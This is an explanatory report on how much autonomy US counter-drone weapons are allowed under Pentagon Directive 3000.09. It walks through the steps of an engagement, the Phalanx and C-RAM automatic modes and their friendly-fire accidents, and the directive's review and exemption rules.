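# How Much Autonomy US Counter-Drone Weapons Are Permitted

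## The steps of a counter-drone engagement and where a person can decide

A counter-drone system combines sensors, command software and weapons to detect and stop drones. US forces use these systems at bases, on ships and with troops in the field. The software monitors the radar and tracks whatever the radar detects. In some weapons, it can also select a target and fire. The Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since September 2025) permits this under certain conditions. To understand those conditions, a reader needs to know the steps from detecting a drone to stopping it, and which of them a person still performs.

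### The drones and the weapons against them

Most of the drones at issue are small. The U.S. Army's *Counter-Unmanned Aircraft System (C-UAS)* (2023), a manual for brigades and smaller units, sorts drones into five groups by weight, altitude and speed. Group 1 drones weigh up to 20 pounds and fly slower than 100 knots (115 mph). Group 2 drones weigh 21 to 55 pounds and can reach 250 knots (about 290 mph). Ordinary commercial quadcopters are much slower than either limit. *Small Drones, Big Problems*, an article in the trade magazine Inside Unmanned Systems, describes a June 2026 handbook from Joint Interagency Task Force 401, the Pentagon-led office that coordinates counter-drone work. The handbook lists typical quadcopter speeds of 20 to 45 mph, altitudes of 100 to 500 feet and flight times of 15 to 40 minutes. It lists speeds of 70 to 140 mph for drones in the class of the Iranian Shahed,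 which flies into its target and explodes. The Shahed belongs to the Army's Group 3 (56 to 1,320 pounds). According to the Army, its existing air and missile defenses can deal with drones of that size and larger but have trouble tracking, identifying and defeating small ones, which show up poorly on radar.

The part of the system that stops the drone is the effector. The main kinds are these:

- Guns, from rifles to vehicle-mounted machine guns and larger, put enough rounds in the drone's path that some of them hit it.
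- Interceptors, which may be missiles or other drones, fly to the target and ram it or explode close by.
- Nets and streamers tangle the drone or its propellers.
- Lasers heat one spot on the drone until something fails.
- High-power microwave weapons disrupt or burn out the drone's electronics.
- Jammers drown out the control link or the satellite navigation signal on which the drone depends.
- Spoofing and takeover tools feed the drone false navigation signals or false commands.

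A jammed drone can crash and do damage on the ground, even though jamming seems milder than gunfire. Pentagon policy on autonomy covers both jamming and gunfire, so the question of who picks the target applies to both.

### One drone, from detection to the check afterwards

If a radar detects a quadcopter two miles from a base and flying toward it at 45 mph, the defenders have 160 seconds before it arrives. U.S. Army doctrine divides their response into detecting, tracking, identifying, deciding and engaging, with a second engagement if the first fails.

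Detection turns raw signals (radar echoes, radio traffic between the drone and its controller, propeller noise, heat) into a report that something is there. At a defended site, sensors and their software normally do this. In field units, soldiers also do it as "air guards", who scan the sky by eye from 20 degrees above the horizon to 20 degrees below it. No type of sensor detects everything, so the Army advises units to mix them.

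Each sensor report gives the drone's estimated position at one instant. Tracking combines these reports into a track, a record of the positions over time that shows where the drone is heading and how fast. The operator may see the track as a circle on a map, sized to the likely error, as a line of bearing, or only as an alert for one quadrant of the sky. Software does nearly all of this work. According to Inside Unmanned Systems, the task force's handbook gives tracking and cueing sensors as examples of routine jobs for automation.

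In the identification step, people and software label the track as friendly, neutral, hostile or unknown, using whatever else the defenders know, such as the drone's size and shape, its radio signals and where friendly aircraft ought to be. A program may suggest the label, but the Army expects each brigade to settle in advance who has the authority to identify. Identification is hard because both sides may fly the same model, and many friendly drones lack identification friend or foe (IFF), the coded radio exchange by which an aircraft shows that it is friendly. If a track is mislabelled, an operator who must approve the shot can still make the wrong decision.

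The decision to engage covers both whether to stop the drone and how. It depends on the labelled track, the rules in force and the surroundings, including whatever a stray round or a falling drone might hit. The result is an order to use a particular effector or to wait. Usually a person with engagement authority, meaning the power to order or approve an engagement, makes the decision, and software may have ranked the candidates beforehand. In an autonomous weapon, the software decides, within limits that someone set before the drone appeared.

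In the firing step, the weapon uses that order and continuously updated tracking data to fire a burst or beam, launch an interceptor or send a jamming signal. Even when a person gave the order, software may aim the weapon, choose the moment to fire and handle terminal guidance, which uses an interceptor's own sensor to steer it through the last part of its flight.

The defenders then use sensors and software to check whether the first attempt worked. They keep tracking the drone and have other weapons ready in case the first one missed. A crew with a jammer keeps jamming until the drone is inoperable. If the first attempt fails, the defenders can try again, but a drone that started 160 seconds away does not leave time for many attempts. Whether a person has to approve the next shot depends on how the weapon works and on local rules.

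### Who selects the target

The governing policy is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited as Directive 3000.09. It classifies weapons solely by who selects the target. Selecting a target means identifying an individual target, or a specific group of targets, for engagement.

A semi-autonomous weapon system is designed to engage only targets that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. In an operator-supervised autonomous weapon system, an operator can stop an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. The system still counts as autonomous because the weapon selects the targets.

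A gun's category depends on whether a person or the software selects the target, not on which one fires. If an operator clicks on one track and the software then turns the gun, calculates the lead and fires when the aim is good, the gun is semi-autonomous. If the operator instead turns on a mode in which the gun fires at anything that comes within a kilometer above a certain speed, the gun is autonomous, even though a person chose the distance and speed. With a stop button, it is operator-supervised autonomous.

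Groups of drones complicate the test. The directive counts a "particular flight of enemy aircraft" as a specific target group, but not a general class or type of target. An operator who selects six drones approaching from the north has therefore selected a target group, while one who tells the system to shoot any Shahed has only named a type and left the selection to the weapon. The directive is less clear about cases in between. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) raises the question of whether weapons may hunt tanks one by one if their formation scatters after a commander has approved an attack on it. The same problem arises if the six drones split up on the way in, which they can do much faster than tanks.

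### Why talk of "the loop" misleads

Journalists, academics and officials often describe these weapons by whether a human is in, on or out of the decision loop. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, matches "human in the loop" to semi-autonomous weapons, "on the loop" to supervised autonomous ones and "out of the loop" to fully autonomous ones. The directive's definitions don't use these phrases.

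The terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" don't specify which step the person takes part in. An operator who picks the track while software aims, times and guides the shot is in the loop only for target selection. "On the loop" describes an autonomous weapon, though it sounds as if person and machine share control. If the operator does nothing, a semi-autonomous weapon has no target and doesn't fire, but a supervised autonomous weapon shoots, so an operator who was slow or distracted has in effect agreed to the shot.

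The term "out of the loop" is also misleading, because a person still decides to use the weapon. The directive requires that every weapon it covers, including autonomous ones, allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service, this judgment includes how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and does not require manual control. A commander who turns on an automatic gun for one night over one stretch of airspace has therefore exercised some judgment. Whether that is enough is debatable, because the US government treats "appropriate" as a flexible term with no fixed level.

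It is also getting harder to tell where in an engagement a person decides. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the kill chain, all the steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. The proposal makes some sense for counter-drone work, because a person who approves a target that software has found, labelled and ranked is in the loop, but perhaps only in a limited sense.

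### Rules of engagement and weapon control orders

Standing instructions narrow the decision before any drone shows up. Rules of engagement lay down the circumstances in which a force may use its weapons, and the limits on how. Within them, a headquarters issues weapon control orders, which the U.S. Army calls weapon control status. There are three:

- Under weapons hold, crews may fire only in self-defense or when a proper higher authority orders it.
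- Under weapons tight, they may engage only drones that they have identified as hostile under the rules of engagement.
- Under weapons free, they may engage any drone that they have not positively identified as friendly.

Weapons tight and weapons free differ on unknown tracks, which a crew may shoot down only under weapons free. A headquarters can set separate orders for different weapons, blocks of airspace or types of aircraft, so the same crew might be under weapons free for small drones and weapons hold for helicopters. These definitions come from the 2023 edition of the manual; the Army published a newer one in May 2025, according to Soldier Systems' *US Army Publishes ATP 3-01.81, Counter-Unmanned Aircraft System (C-UAS) Operations*.

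These orders set how much evidence is needed to fire, but not whether a person or a program fires. A soldier with a rifle, for example, can be under weapons free. The orders still matter for autonomy because an autonomous weapon that followed weapons free literally would fire on anything it failed to recognize as friendly.

Commanders can also delegate engagement authority to more junior people. This speeds up engagements but, according to the Army manual, increases the risk that units will shoot down their own drones.

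### Capability, fielding policy and permission to use

People debating autonomous weapons often conflate three things that can differ for the same weapon: what the machine can do, what policy allows the Pentagon to field, and what a commander allows a crew to switch on.

A weapon's technical capability does not fully determine how much autonomy it has in use. Anduril, a US defense company, makes a family of drones called Altius, which are strike weapons rather than counter-drone weapons but illustrate the point. According to Just Security, they can carry out an entire mission alone, and Anduril has marketed them with an operator "on the loop". But in a 2023 interview, the company's chief executive said that the operator still makes the final decision on whether to engage, so the drones reportedly operate as semi-autonomous weapons even though they could be autonomous.

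Directive 3000.09 sets the policy for fielding weapons. Under the directive, fielding a weapon means putting it into operational use or making it available for such use, as opposed to testing it or using it in exercises. Some autonomous weapons need approval from three top officials, while others are exempt, including certain supervised weapons that defend bases and ships. The Congressional Research Service notes that the directive does not ban autonomous weapons, contrary to a number of news reports. The policy still applies to a weapon with an autonomous mode if it also has a semi-autonomous mode. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), of June 5, ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, but no revised version appears to have become public by early December.

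Commanders give permission to use a weapon. They can be stricter than the policy and keep an automatic mode switched off, but not looser. The Department of Defense directive requires combatant commanders, who run US operations in each region or field, to use a weapon in line with its approval as autonomous or semi-autonomous.

Commanders have a lot of room within those bounds, particularly at home. The Department of War's *C-UAS Policy in the U.S. Homeland*, a fact sheet on a memorandum of December 8, 2025, explains that the Pentagon deliberately left out "overly prescriptive engagement criteria" and gave commanders 60 days to write procedures for their own installations. What a crew may do can therefore differ from base to base. Troops need to know what they are permitted to do before a drone arrives, so JIATF 401's *Joint Interagency Task Force 401 publishes counter-drone handbook* (2026)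 lists permissions as well as knowledge among the things training should give them.

The handbook anticipates that more autonomy will be allowed in combat zones than in the United States. The directive leaves room for weapons whose software selects the target, so the handbook's statement that artificial intelligence "does not counter drones. People do" is better read as advice from an orientation guide than as a description of what policy permits.

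Senior leaders are meanwhile pushing for faster approvals. On November 5, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senior officials to record any delay or denial of their requests to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction" and to report it to the task force, as Vincent reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (2026). The reported provisions concern approvals, and none of them lets software select targets.

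## Automatic firing modes of the Phalanx and C-RAM guns

Since 1980, the U.S. Navy has had a gun whose software can select a target and fire at it. The Phalanx is a radar-guided 20 mm gun with six rotating barrels, designed to destroy missiles and aircraft that have got past a ship's other defenses. The Army later put the same gun on a trailer to protect bases from rockets and mortars, and calls this version C-RAM, for counter-rocket, artillery and mortar. Neither weapon was developed to counter small drones, but the Navy now lists drones among the Phalanx's targets, and the gun's long service shows how an automatic firing mode works and can go wrong.

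### How the Phalanx picks and hits a target

The Phalanx mount combines the gun, its radars and its computer in one unit. It needs little from the ship except electricity and cooling water, so it can keep working after damage to the ship's main sensors. The drawback is that the computer bases its decisions mostly on its own radar's measurements.

A search antenna under the gun's white dome measures the bearing, range, speed, heading and altitude of whatever is in the air nearby. The computer then applies three main tests to each track:

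- Is the object getting closer? The computer discards anything moving away.
- Could it hit the ship? If the object is not heading straight in, the computer works out from its course and speed whether it could still turn and do so.
- Is its speed between a minimum and a maximum? The operator can adjust both limits, within what the system allows.

None of these tests identifies the object. The Phalanx does not read IFF signals, so a friendly jet flying low and fast toward the ship could pass all three.

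Once a track passes, the mount swings toward it, and a second antenna with a narrower, more precise view takes over at about 8 km. The gun opens fire at about 2 km. Its radar then follows both the target and the outgoing shells, and the computer adjusts the aim while the gun fires to close the gap between them. The National Research Council's *Naval Forces' Capability for Theater Missile Defense* (2001) calls this closed-loop tracking. The gun also scatters its shells on purpose to make up for small pointing errors.

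The computer keeps tracking the target to check whether the shells have destroyed it. According to the U.S. Navy fact sheet *MK 15* (2021), the Phalanx is the only deployed close-in weapon that can perform every step from search to this final check autonomously.

### Why a few seconds matter

An anti-ship missile flying at 300 meters per second (about 670 mph) crosses the gun's effective range of roughly 1.5 km in five seconds. At 75 rounds per second, the gun can fire about 375 shells in that time.

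The National Research Council rated the gun's effectiveness as low inside 500 meters, which leaves a little over three of those five seconds for more effective fire. Inside that range, the only reliable way to stop a missile is to set off its warhead. A missile that breaks up so close can still throw wreckage into the ship. In a 1983 exercise, the frigate USS Antrim destroyed a target drone with its Phalanx, but the debris bounced off the sea, hit the ship and killed a civilian instructor.

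Shells also take time to arrive. They leave the barrel at about 1,100 meters per second. If the gun fires when the missile is 2 km away, the first shells meet it about 1.4 seconds later, at a distance of almost 1.6 km (ignoring air resistance). The missile then needs 3.6 seconds to reach the 500-meter mark. If an operator has to approve the shot and takes two seconds, which is fairly quick, the missile is 1.4 km away when the gun fires and the first shells meet it at 1.1 km. This delay cuts the useful hitting time by almost half, from 3.6 seconds to two.

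The Navy openly makes this argument for automatic fire. *Close-in Weapons Systems* (Kunstmann, 2025), an article from one of the Navy's weapons laboratories, describes the guns' automated responses as faster than human reactions. But the calculation covers only the final decision to fire. The same missile takes 20 seconds to fly from 8 km, where the precise antenna picks it up, to 2 km. An attentive operator can use those 20 seconds to stop an engagement that looks wrong or prepare to approve one that looks right.

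### What the operator does in each mode

Operators control the Phalanx from a panel near the gun or one in the combat information center, the room where the crew directs the ship's combat operations. The U.S. Navy's *Fire Controlman, Volume 2* (2003), a training manual for the sailors who run these systems, describes two primary modes.

In automatic mode, the computer selects the target, fires, and determines whether the target has been destroyed. The operator watches and can stop the engagement with a manual override. In manual mode, the computer still searches for, tracks and identifies threats, but it only displays a "recommend fire" signal, and the operator must fire the gun.

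"Hold fire" is a standard order in Navy gunnery and can apply whichever mode a gun is in. *Gunnery Officer*, a Navy course on the Federation of American Scientists website, defines it as an order not to open fire, or to stop firing. The crew keeps the aiming calculation after a "check fire" order so it can resume firing, but drops it after "cease fire" while continuing to track. The Phalanx can also be put in standby, in which it does not engage anything.

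Under Directive 3000.09, a Phalanx in automatic mode is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon system, and it falls under the exemption for such systems when they defend ships and bases. In manual mode, it is closer to a semi-autonomous system.

The override gives the operator less control than its name suggests, because the gun fires another 150 shells if the operator takes two seconds to notice a mistake and react. The settings the crew chooses beforehand, such as the speed limits and the mode, are more useful controls.

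Crews have had good reasons to avoid automatic mode. On May 17, 1987, an Iraqi fighter fired two Exocet missiles at the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf and killed 37 sailors. The ship's captain, Glenn Brindel, told reporters that the crew normally kept the Phalanx in manual because in automatic it might shoot at non-hostile low-flying aircraft, the Los Angeles Times reported in *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*. Brindel said the crew was switching the gun to automatic when the first missile hit.

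The Navy's investigators found that the Phalanx was even less ready. According to their report, released in redacted form (U.S. Navy, 2018), the gun was still in standby and the technician assigned to operate it had left the room on personal business. According to a timeline in the U.S. Naval Institute's *stark report*, the crew put the gun into standby at about 9:08 p.m., around a minute before a lookout reported an incoming missile.

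The officers on watch had assumed that the Iraqi jet would fly harmlessly past, and the ship used no weapons or decoys, so the choice of manual mode does not fully explain the deaths. Automatic mode could have helped only if someone had switched it on before the crew believed the ship was under attack, and US forces considered Iraqi aircraft friendly at the time.

### Rule-based automation in Aegis and other ship systems

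Navy ships apply the same approach to whole sets of weapons. Aegis, the combat system on the Navy's cruisers and destroyers, connects a powerful radar to the ship's missiles and guns. The U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021) describes it as an automated system that works "from detection to kill" and can track more than 100 objects at once. NAVSEA, the command that develops and buys the Navy's ships and their weapons, presents Aegis's reduced dependence on operators as one of the system's central features.

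Crews control this kind of automation with rules they enter in advance, which the Navy calls doctrine. According to *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a military specification for ship combat system manuals, doctrine selects and adjusts the system's automated reactions to threats. The manuals must cover manual, semiautomatic and automatic ways of pairing a threat with a weapon, and what to do when equipment is damaged.

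For example, a crew might enter a rule covering any unidentified track that comes from the north, flying below 300 meters and faster than 200 meters per second. The operator still selects the target if the rule only makes the system propose a missile for the operator to approve, but the software selects it if the rule also releases the missile.

Many ships without Aegis have the Ship Self-Defense System, which offers a similar choice. According to *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)*, a Navy training text, the system either recommends engagements to operators or, in automatic mode, fires the weapons, jams the threat and launches decoys itself. It also combines tracks from several radars with IFF replies, a check the Phalanx lacks on its own. For the Sea Sparrow, a short-range ship defense missile, the National Research Council described an automatic fire control system with a crew "only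 to intervene". The Phalanx is thus the best-known example of an ordinary naval practice of letting software fire on incoming missiles.

### C-RAM, the version for land

In 2004, the Army asked for a weapon it could field quickly against the rockets and mortars hitting its bases in Iraq. It tested a land-based Phalanx that November and deployed the first guns to Iraq in 2005. Each gun is a modified Block 1B, the Navy's current model, on a trailer with its own generator.

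The biggest change is that the gun no longer depends on its own radar to find targets. NavWeaps' *Description for Phalanx*, an entry in an online naval weapons reference, describes a network that links the gun to two types of Army radar. These detect a rocket or mortar round in flight and trace its path back to its launch point. The network then turns on strobe lights so that people can take cover, and "authorizes" the gun to fire.

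The two guns also fire different ammunition. The Navy's gun fires solid tungsten rounds, and those that miss fall into the sea. On land, missed rounds would fall on the base or the town next to it, so the Army's gun fires explosive shells that explode when they hit the target or, if they miss, destroy themselves when their tracer burns out. This greatly reduces the danger to people below, although fragments still fall.

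Friendly aircraft are a harder problem on land. Helicopters and transport planes come and go at the bases that C-RAM defends, and the gun cannot read their IFF signals. Software is unlikely to mistake a helicopter for a mortar round, which is small and follows a predictable arc. The greater danger is that a helicopter crosses the line of fire, so a person or another part of the network has to make sure the airspace is clear. Crews on land have reportedly left this to a person, who authorizes the gun to fire once no friendly aircraft is in the way.

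NavWeaps' account does not settle whether the Army allows its crews to run C-RAM fully automatically, because "authorizes" could mean that the network releases the gun by itself or that it passes on a person's approval. The Navy's manual lists automatic as one of the two primary modes on ships, but it does not set rules for Army units. Defense Industry Daily's *Phalanx CIWS* describes the gun from which C-RAM derives as able to fire "either autonomously or under manual command", so the technology would allow automatic fire, but this is not evidence of what commanders let crews switch on.

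If an operator approves each shot but checks only for friendly aircraft, the software still determines whether the incoming object is a mortar round.

By 2008, more than 20 C-RAM guns were protecting bases in and around the Middle East. A spokesman for Raytheon, the manufacturer, said the guns had defeated 105 attacks, mostly by mortars. This figure does not give a success rate without the number of attempts. US forces also used C-RAM against rockets at Kabul airport during the withdrawal from Afghanistan in August 2021. Each gun reportedly covers about 1.3 square kilometers, a circle with a radius of about 640 meters, so a large airfield needs several.

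### The Phalanx in combat and its accidents

On January 30, 2024, the Houthi movement in Yemen fired an anti-ship cruise missile toward the Red Sea. It came within a mile of the destroyer USS Gravely before the ship's Phalanx shot it down, the first time a Phalanx had destroyed a Houthi missile. Nobody was hurt, and the ship was undamaged.

At 300 meters per second, a missile covers a mile in a little over five seconds, so the gun was working in the conditions it was designed for. We can't tell from the shootdown whether the crew had the gun in automatic mode. We can also learn little from it about drones, which are usually much slower than a cruise missile.

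On February 25, 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi battery fired Silkworm missiles toward a group of allied ships. The battleship USS Missouri launched chaff, a cloud of reflective material that creates false radar echoes. The frigate USS Jarrett, a few miles away, had its Phalanx in automatic target-acquisition mode. The gun locked onto the chaff and fired a burst, and four rounds struck the Missouri. No one aboard was injured, and missiles from the British destroyer HMS Gloucester ended the Iraqi attack. *TAB H -- Friendly-fire Incidents*, part of a later Pentagon study of the war, lists mostly tank fire and includes this as its only Phalanx case.

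The Jarrett incident was a failure of automation. The gun's software selected targets by their radar returns and mistook the chaff, a decoy, for a threat without anyone having picked it as a target. People contributed by leaving the gun in automatic with a friendly ship, the Missouri, in the line of fire. The Missouri was between 3.7 and 5.6 km away, more than twice the gun's effective range, so rounds can still hit a ship at distances where they can't reliably stop a missile.

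During an exercise off the US East Coast in October 1989, the Phalanx on USS El Paso hit a target drone, then fired again as the drone fell toward the sea. The second burst struck the bridge of USS Iwo Jima, killing an officer and injuring a petty officer. The gun failed at the last step of the engagement, checking whether the target was still dangerous, because it treated falling wreckage as a continuing attack.

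On June 4, 1996, the Japanese destroyer Yugiri accidentally shot down an American A-6 attack aircraft with its Phalanx during firing practice in the Pacific. The A-6 was towing the target, and both crew members ejected safely. The weather was clear and the towed banner was made to reflect radar well, according to The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane*. The gun had either locked onto the aircraft from the start or picked up the target and then followed the tow cable to the plane.

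Investigators blamed the ship's gunnery officer, who had ordered the gun to fire before the A-6 was out of its reach. The shootdown was therefore mainly a human error, and keeping a person in charge of firing did not prevent it. The gun's tracking also contributed, because the officer presumably expected the gun to hit the banner. The Phalanx had no IFF check, which might have caught the mistake.

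### What carries over to small, slow drones

The Phalanx can track its own shells and correct its aim against drones as it does against other targets. Self-destructing ammunition is just as important when the target is a drone over a base. The Navy's Block 1B model adds an infrared camera that helps find small boats, helicopters and drones, and lets an operator look at the target before firing.

People are also more involved when the gun uses the camera. According to an older U.S. Navy fact sheet, archived in 2004, the gun engaged missiles and aircraft automatically, while a "man-in-the-loop" system dealt with surface craft, helicopters and small aircraft that terrorists might use. The 2021 version adds drones to that second group and describes automatic engagement only for anti-ship missiles and high-speed aircraft. Because it no longer mentions the person in the loop, it suggests but does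 not prove that crews still engage drones manually.

The tests that the Phalanx's software applies are less suited to quadcopters than to missiles. A minimum speed is a good way to exclude things that aren't missiles, but it may also exclude a quadcopter, which can hover. If the crew lowers the limit, more helicopters, light aircraft and birds become possible targets. The test of whether an object could still turn and hit the ship is also less selective, because a quadcopter can turn in almost any direction at any time.

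Speed is also a weaker argument for automatic firing against drones than against missiles, at least when drones come one at a time. A missile crosses 1.5 km in five seconds, while a quadcopter at 45 mph needs about 75 seconds and a Shahed-type drone at 140 mph needs about 24. That is often enough time for an operator with a camera to look and decide whether to fire. If many drones arrived together, the operator would no longer have that much time for each one.

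They would also use up the ammunition. The magazine holds 1,550 rounds, and the gun typically fires 100 or more at each target, so the crew would have to reload after perhaps 15 drones. At the slower rate of 3,000 rounds per minute that the Navy lists for small boats and drones, the gun would empty its magazine in 31 seconds of firing.

Friendly drones are the hardest problem for an automatic mode that relies on speed and course. Few friendly aircraft at sea have any reason to fly low and straight at a warship at missile speed. But a base's own drones fly toward it whenever they return, often at the same speed as attacking drones.

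## What Pentagon Directive 3000.09 says about defensive weapons

The Navy can field the Phalanx with an automatic mode without special approval from the Pentagon's leadership, because Directive 3000.09 exempts supervised weapons that defend ships. The directive has four such exemptions, and a counter-drone weapon may qualify under any of them. Exempt weapons must still follow most of the directive's other rules.

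The January 25, 2023 version of the directive still appears to be in force. In the memorandum NSPM-11, President Trump ordered an update by September 3, 2026, but as of December 6, 2026, the Pentagon had published no revised text and there were no press reports of one. The Pentagon could have issued a revision quietly, but it released both earlier versions to the public.

In the memorandum, the White House asks for a yearly review and an update that keeps the adoption of AI "deliberate" and respects the chain of command, but it does not specify which clauses should change. Its general policy is to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment while keeping AI systems controllable, which it defines as being able to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. A gun that fires by itself while an operator watches could meet that definition. The White House also orders a classified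 annex, so part of the policy on military AI may stay secret.

### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires

The directive's central rule, that a weapon's design must leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment", applies to exempt and non-exempt weapons alike.

The rule requires that the weapon allow people to exercise judgment over the use of force. Whether they do so depends on training, orders and the rules of engagement. The rule applies to commanders as well as operators, so the judgment can come hours before an engagement. For example, a base commander might know that a medical helicopter is due at 2 a.m. and order the crew to keep the automatic mode off from 1:30 to 2:30. The commander has then exercised judgment over the use of force without seeing a sensor track.

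The directive does not define "appropriate". In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, a clause-by-clause commentary, Paul Scharre (2023) notes that the Pentagon kept the phrase unchanged from the 2012 version and had made it central to the US position in United Nations talks. Scharre, now at the think tank CNAS, led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive, so he knows what its drafters intended but is not a neutral critic.

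The directive gives the phrase some content by attaching conditions, such as testing, training and clear controls. The 2012 text required these measures to "ensure" that weapons work as expected, while the 2023 revision requires only that they "provide sufficient confidence". The glossary defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still achieving the mission, so the policy accepts some risk of hitting a helicopter flying over a defended base. The under secretary for research and engineering oversees the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but the directive contains no figures.

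### Senior review and how the Pentagon can waive it

An autonomous weapon outside the exemptions needs senior review before formal development and again before fielding, and three officials must approve it each time. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment in the second.

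Formal development starts fairly late. In the largest programs, it begins at "Milestone B", when the Pentagon commits to engineering a product. In others, it begins after the preliminary design review. A team can therefore build and test an early prototype before the first approval, but it cannot send the prototype to a combat zone for operational use, because the directive counts that as fielding.

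Before development, the three officials examine the design and the plans. Among other things, they verify that:

- commanders and operators will be able to exercise appropriate judgment when they use the weapon as planned;
- the weapon will keep its engagements within the time and area that they intend, and otherwise stop or ask an operator;
- the design and the plan for using it account for "risks to non-targets";
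- the test plans cover realistic conditions, including what an enemy might do;
- lawyers have completed a preliminary review.

Before the military fields a weapon, the officials look for evidence that it works as planned. Tests must have shown, for example, that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behavior. The military must also have a way to notice changes in the weapon's surroundings, data or use that could make it fail.

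In 2023, the Pentagon added a check on risks to non-targets, such as friendly and civilian aircraft. The check is only part of the senior review, so it isn't required for a base-defense weapon that is exempt from that review, although the testing and legal duties still address some of the same risks.

Officials must review an approved weapon again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from those they approved. Because drones and the software for stopping them change quickly, counter-drone weapons outside the exemptions could need repeated reviews, depending on how officials interpret "substantially".

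The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". Under the directive's 2012 version, the three reviewing officials requested the waiver together, and it could not cover the legal review. Since 2023, any one of four officials can request it, and the waiver clause no longer makes an exception for the legal review. Another paragraph still requires the military services to conduct legal reviews, so lawyers presumably have to examine a weapon even if it gets a waiver. The waiver also doesn't cover the testing rules.

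### The four exemptions

Paragraph 1.2.d lists the exemptions from senior review. The first covers **semi-autonomous weapons** that the Pentagon does not intend to work autonomously in any mode. A gun that fires only at tracks an operator has selected is exempt. If engineers add an automatic mode, the gun needs senior review unless another exemption covers it. Scharre cites Aegis and the Army's Patriot air defense system as weapons whose modes differ in autonomy.

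The directive's flow chart is slightly looser than the paragraph. Its test is whether the Pentagon intends to use the weapon only as a semi-autonomous one, so a gun with an automatic mode that nobody plans to switch on might pass. The paragraph should prevail because the chart is only an aid to applying the rules.

**Supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles** are exempt under several conditions:

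- The weapon must be operator-supervised.
- The weapon may select only materiel targets.
- Its purpose must be local defense against time-critical or saturation attacks.
- It must defend an installation with personnel, or a platform (such as a ship or truck) with people on board.

The directive leaves "local", "time-critical" and "saturation" undefined. Fifty drones arriving within a minute would be a saturation attack on any ordinary reading, and a missile five seconds from impact is clearly time-critical. A single quadcopter that the defenders have been watching for two minutes is less clearly either. The exemption depends on intended use, so a gun that the Pentagon intends for mass attacks is exempt. But combatant commanders must ensure that their forces don't use weapons outside the exemptions without senior approval. Read strictly, this rule would stop a crew from leaving the automatic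 mode on to deal with every lone, slow drone.

The limit to materiel targets also gives people only partial protection. It excludes a gun that selects soldiers, but it does not exclude one that selects crewed aircraft, because a helicopter is equipment even with a crew inside. Scharre lists aircraft and vehicles among the permitted targets. Friendly pilots therefore have to rely on other safeguards, such as correct identification and an alert operator.

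An automatic gun that defends troops on foot might need senior review, because a foot patrol is neither an installation nor a platform.

**Supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels** are exempt if the vehicle or vessel is on an operational deployment and the targets are materiel. This exemption does not require the attack to be time-critical or a saturation attack, and it omits the words "local defense". Scharre points out that the Pentagon could put a supervised weapon such as Aegis on an uncrewed vessel without special approval. Oddly, an automatic gun that protects an empty boat has fewer conditions to meet than one that protects a barracks. The directive gives no reason, but perhaps its drafters thought that an empty boat has nobody aboard to deal with slower threats, such as a single drone circling overhead.

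**Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force** are exempt if their targets are materiel and they comply with the Pentagon's separate policy on non-lethal weapons. This is the exemption most relevant to jammers. It does not require operator supervision and is not limited to defense. The 2012 version gave "some forms of electronic attack" as an example, which implied that other forms did not qualify. The 2023 version gives no example, which makes it less clear which electronic weapons qualify.

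When the Pentagon treats a weapon as exempt from senior review, it is supposed to record why. The 2023 directive says that its purchasing rules must require this in writing, before formal development and again before fielding. Scharre describes this as a box to check that the old process lacked. Previously, a program could move forward without anyone asking whether the weapon needed senior review.

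### Duties that still bind exempt weapons

Exempt weapons must go through "rigorous" checks of their hardware and software and realistic tests, including against an enemy that adapts. For a counter-drone gun, the tests could include decoys or attackers that fly among friendly drones. If the weapon uses AI, testers must confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram its algorithms on new data. Later changes to the weapon require further tests to confirm that its critical safety features still work.

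These rules apply however the Pentagon buys the weapon, even as it tries to buy counter-drone weapons faster. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a spokesperson for the counter-drone task force who rejected "a slow-moving bureaucracy", and describes the corrected memo that followed in November as an attempt to reform lengthy approval processes. Exempt weapons already skip senior review, so the main risk of buying them faster is inadequate testing.

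The office that oversees operational testing may also shrink. It sets the standards for realistic tests and decides when a changed weapon needs new tests. The Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). With fewer staff, the office would probably check less, even if the directive's wording stayed the same.

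Exempt weapons must also complete their engagements within the time, area and other limits that commanders and operators intend. A weapon that can't must stop or seek more input from an operator. Scharre concludes that the Pentagon cannot field an autonomous weapon without limits on time and geography. But the directive sets no maximum, so a commander could choose one hour and one kilometer, or a month and a stretch of coast, as long as the weapon was built and tested for those limits.

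The directive requires a weapon's controls to show trained operators clearly which actions are theirs and which the weapon will perform. The controls must also report the weapon's status and come with clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. These requirements apply even to an unsupervised jammer. The standard is stricter for operator-supervised weapons, whose operators must be able to stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. A shutdown procedure alone may not meet that standard, since an off switch might take a minute to reach.

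The services must also review whether a weapon complies with domestic and international law, particularly the law of war, before they buy or modify it. They must certify that operators are trained to exercise appropriate judgment. Anyone who orders the weapon's use or operates it must follow its safety rules and the rules of engagement.

### What changed between 2012 and 2023

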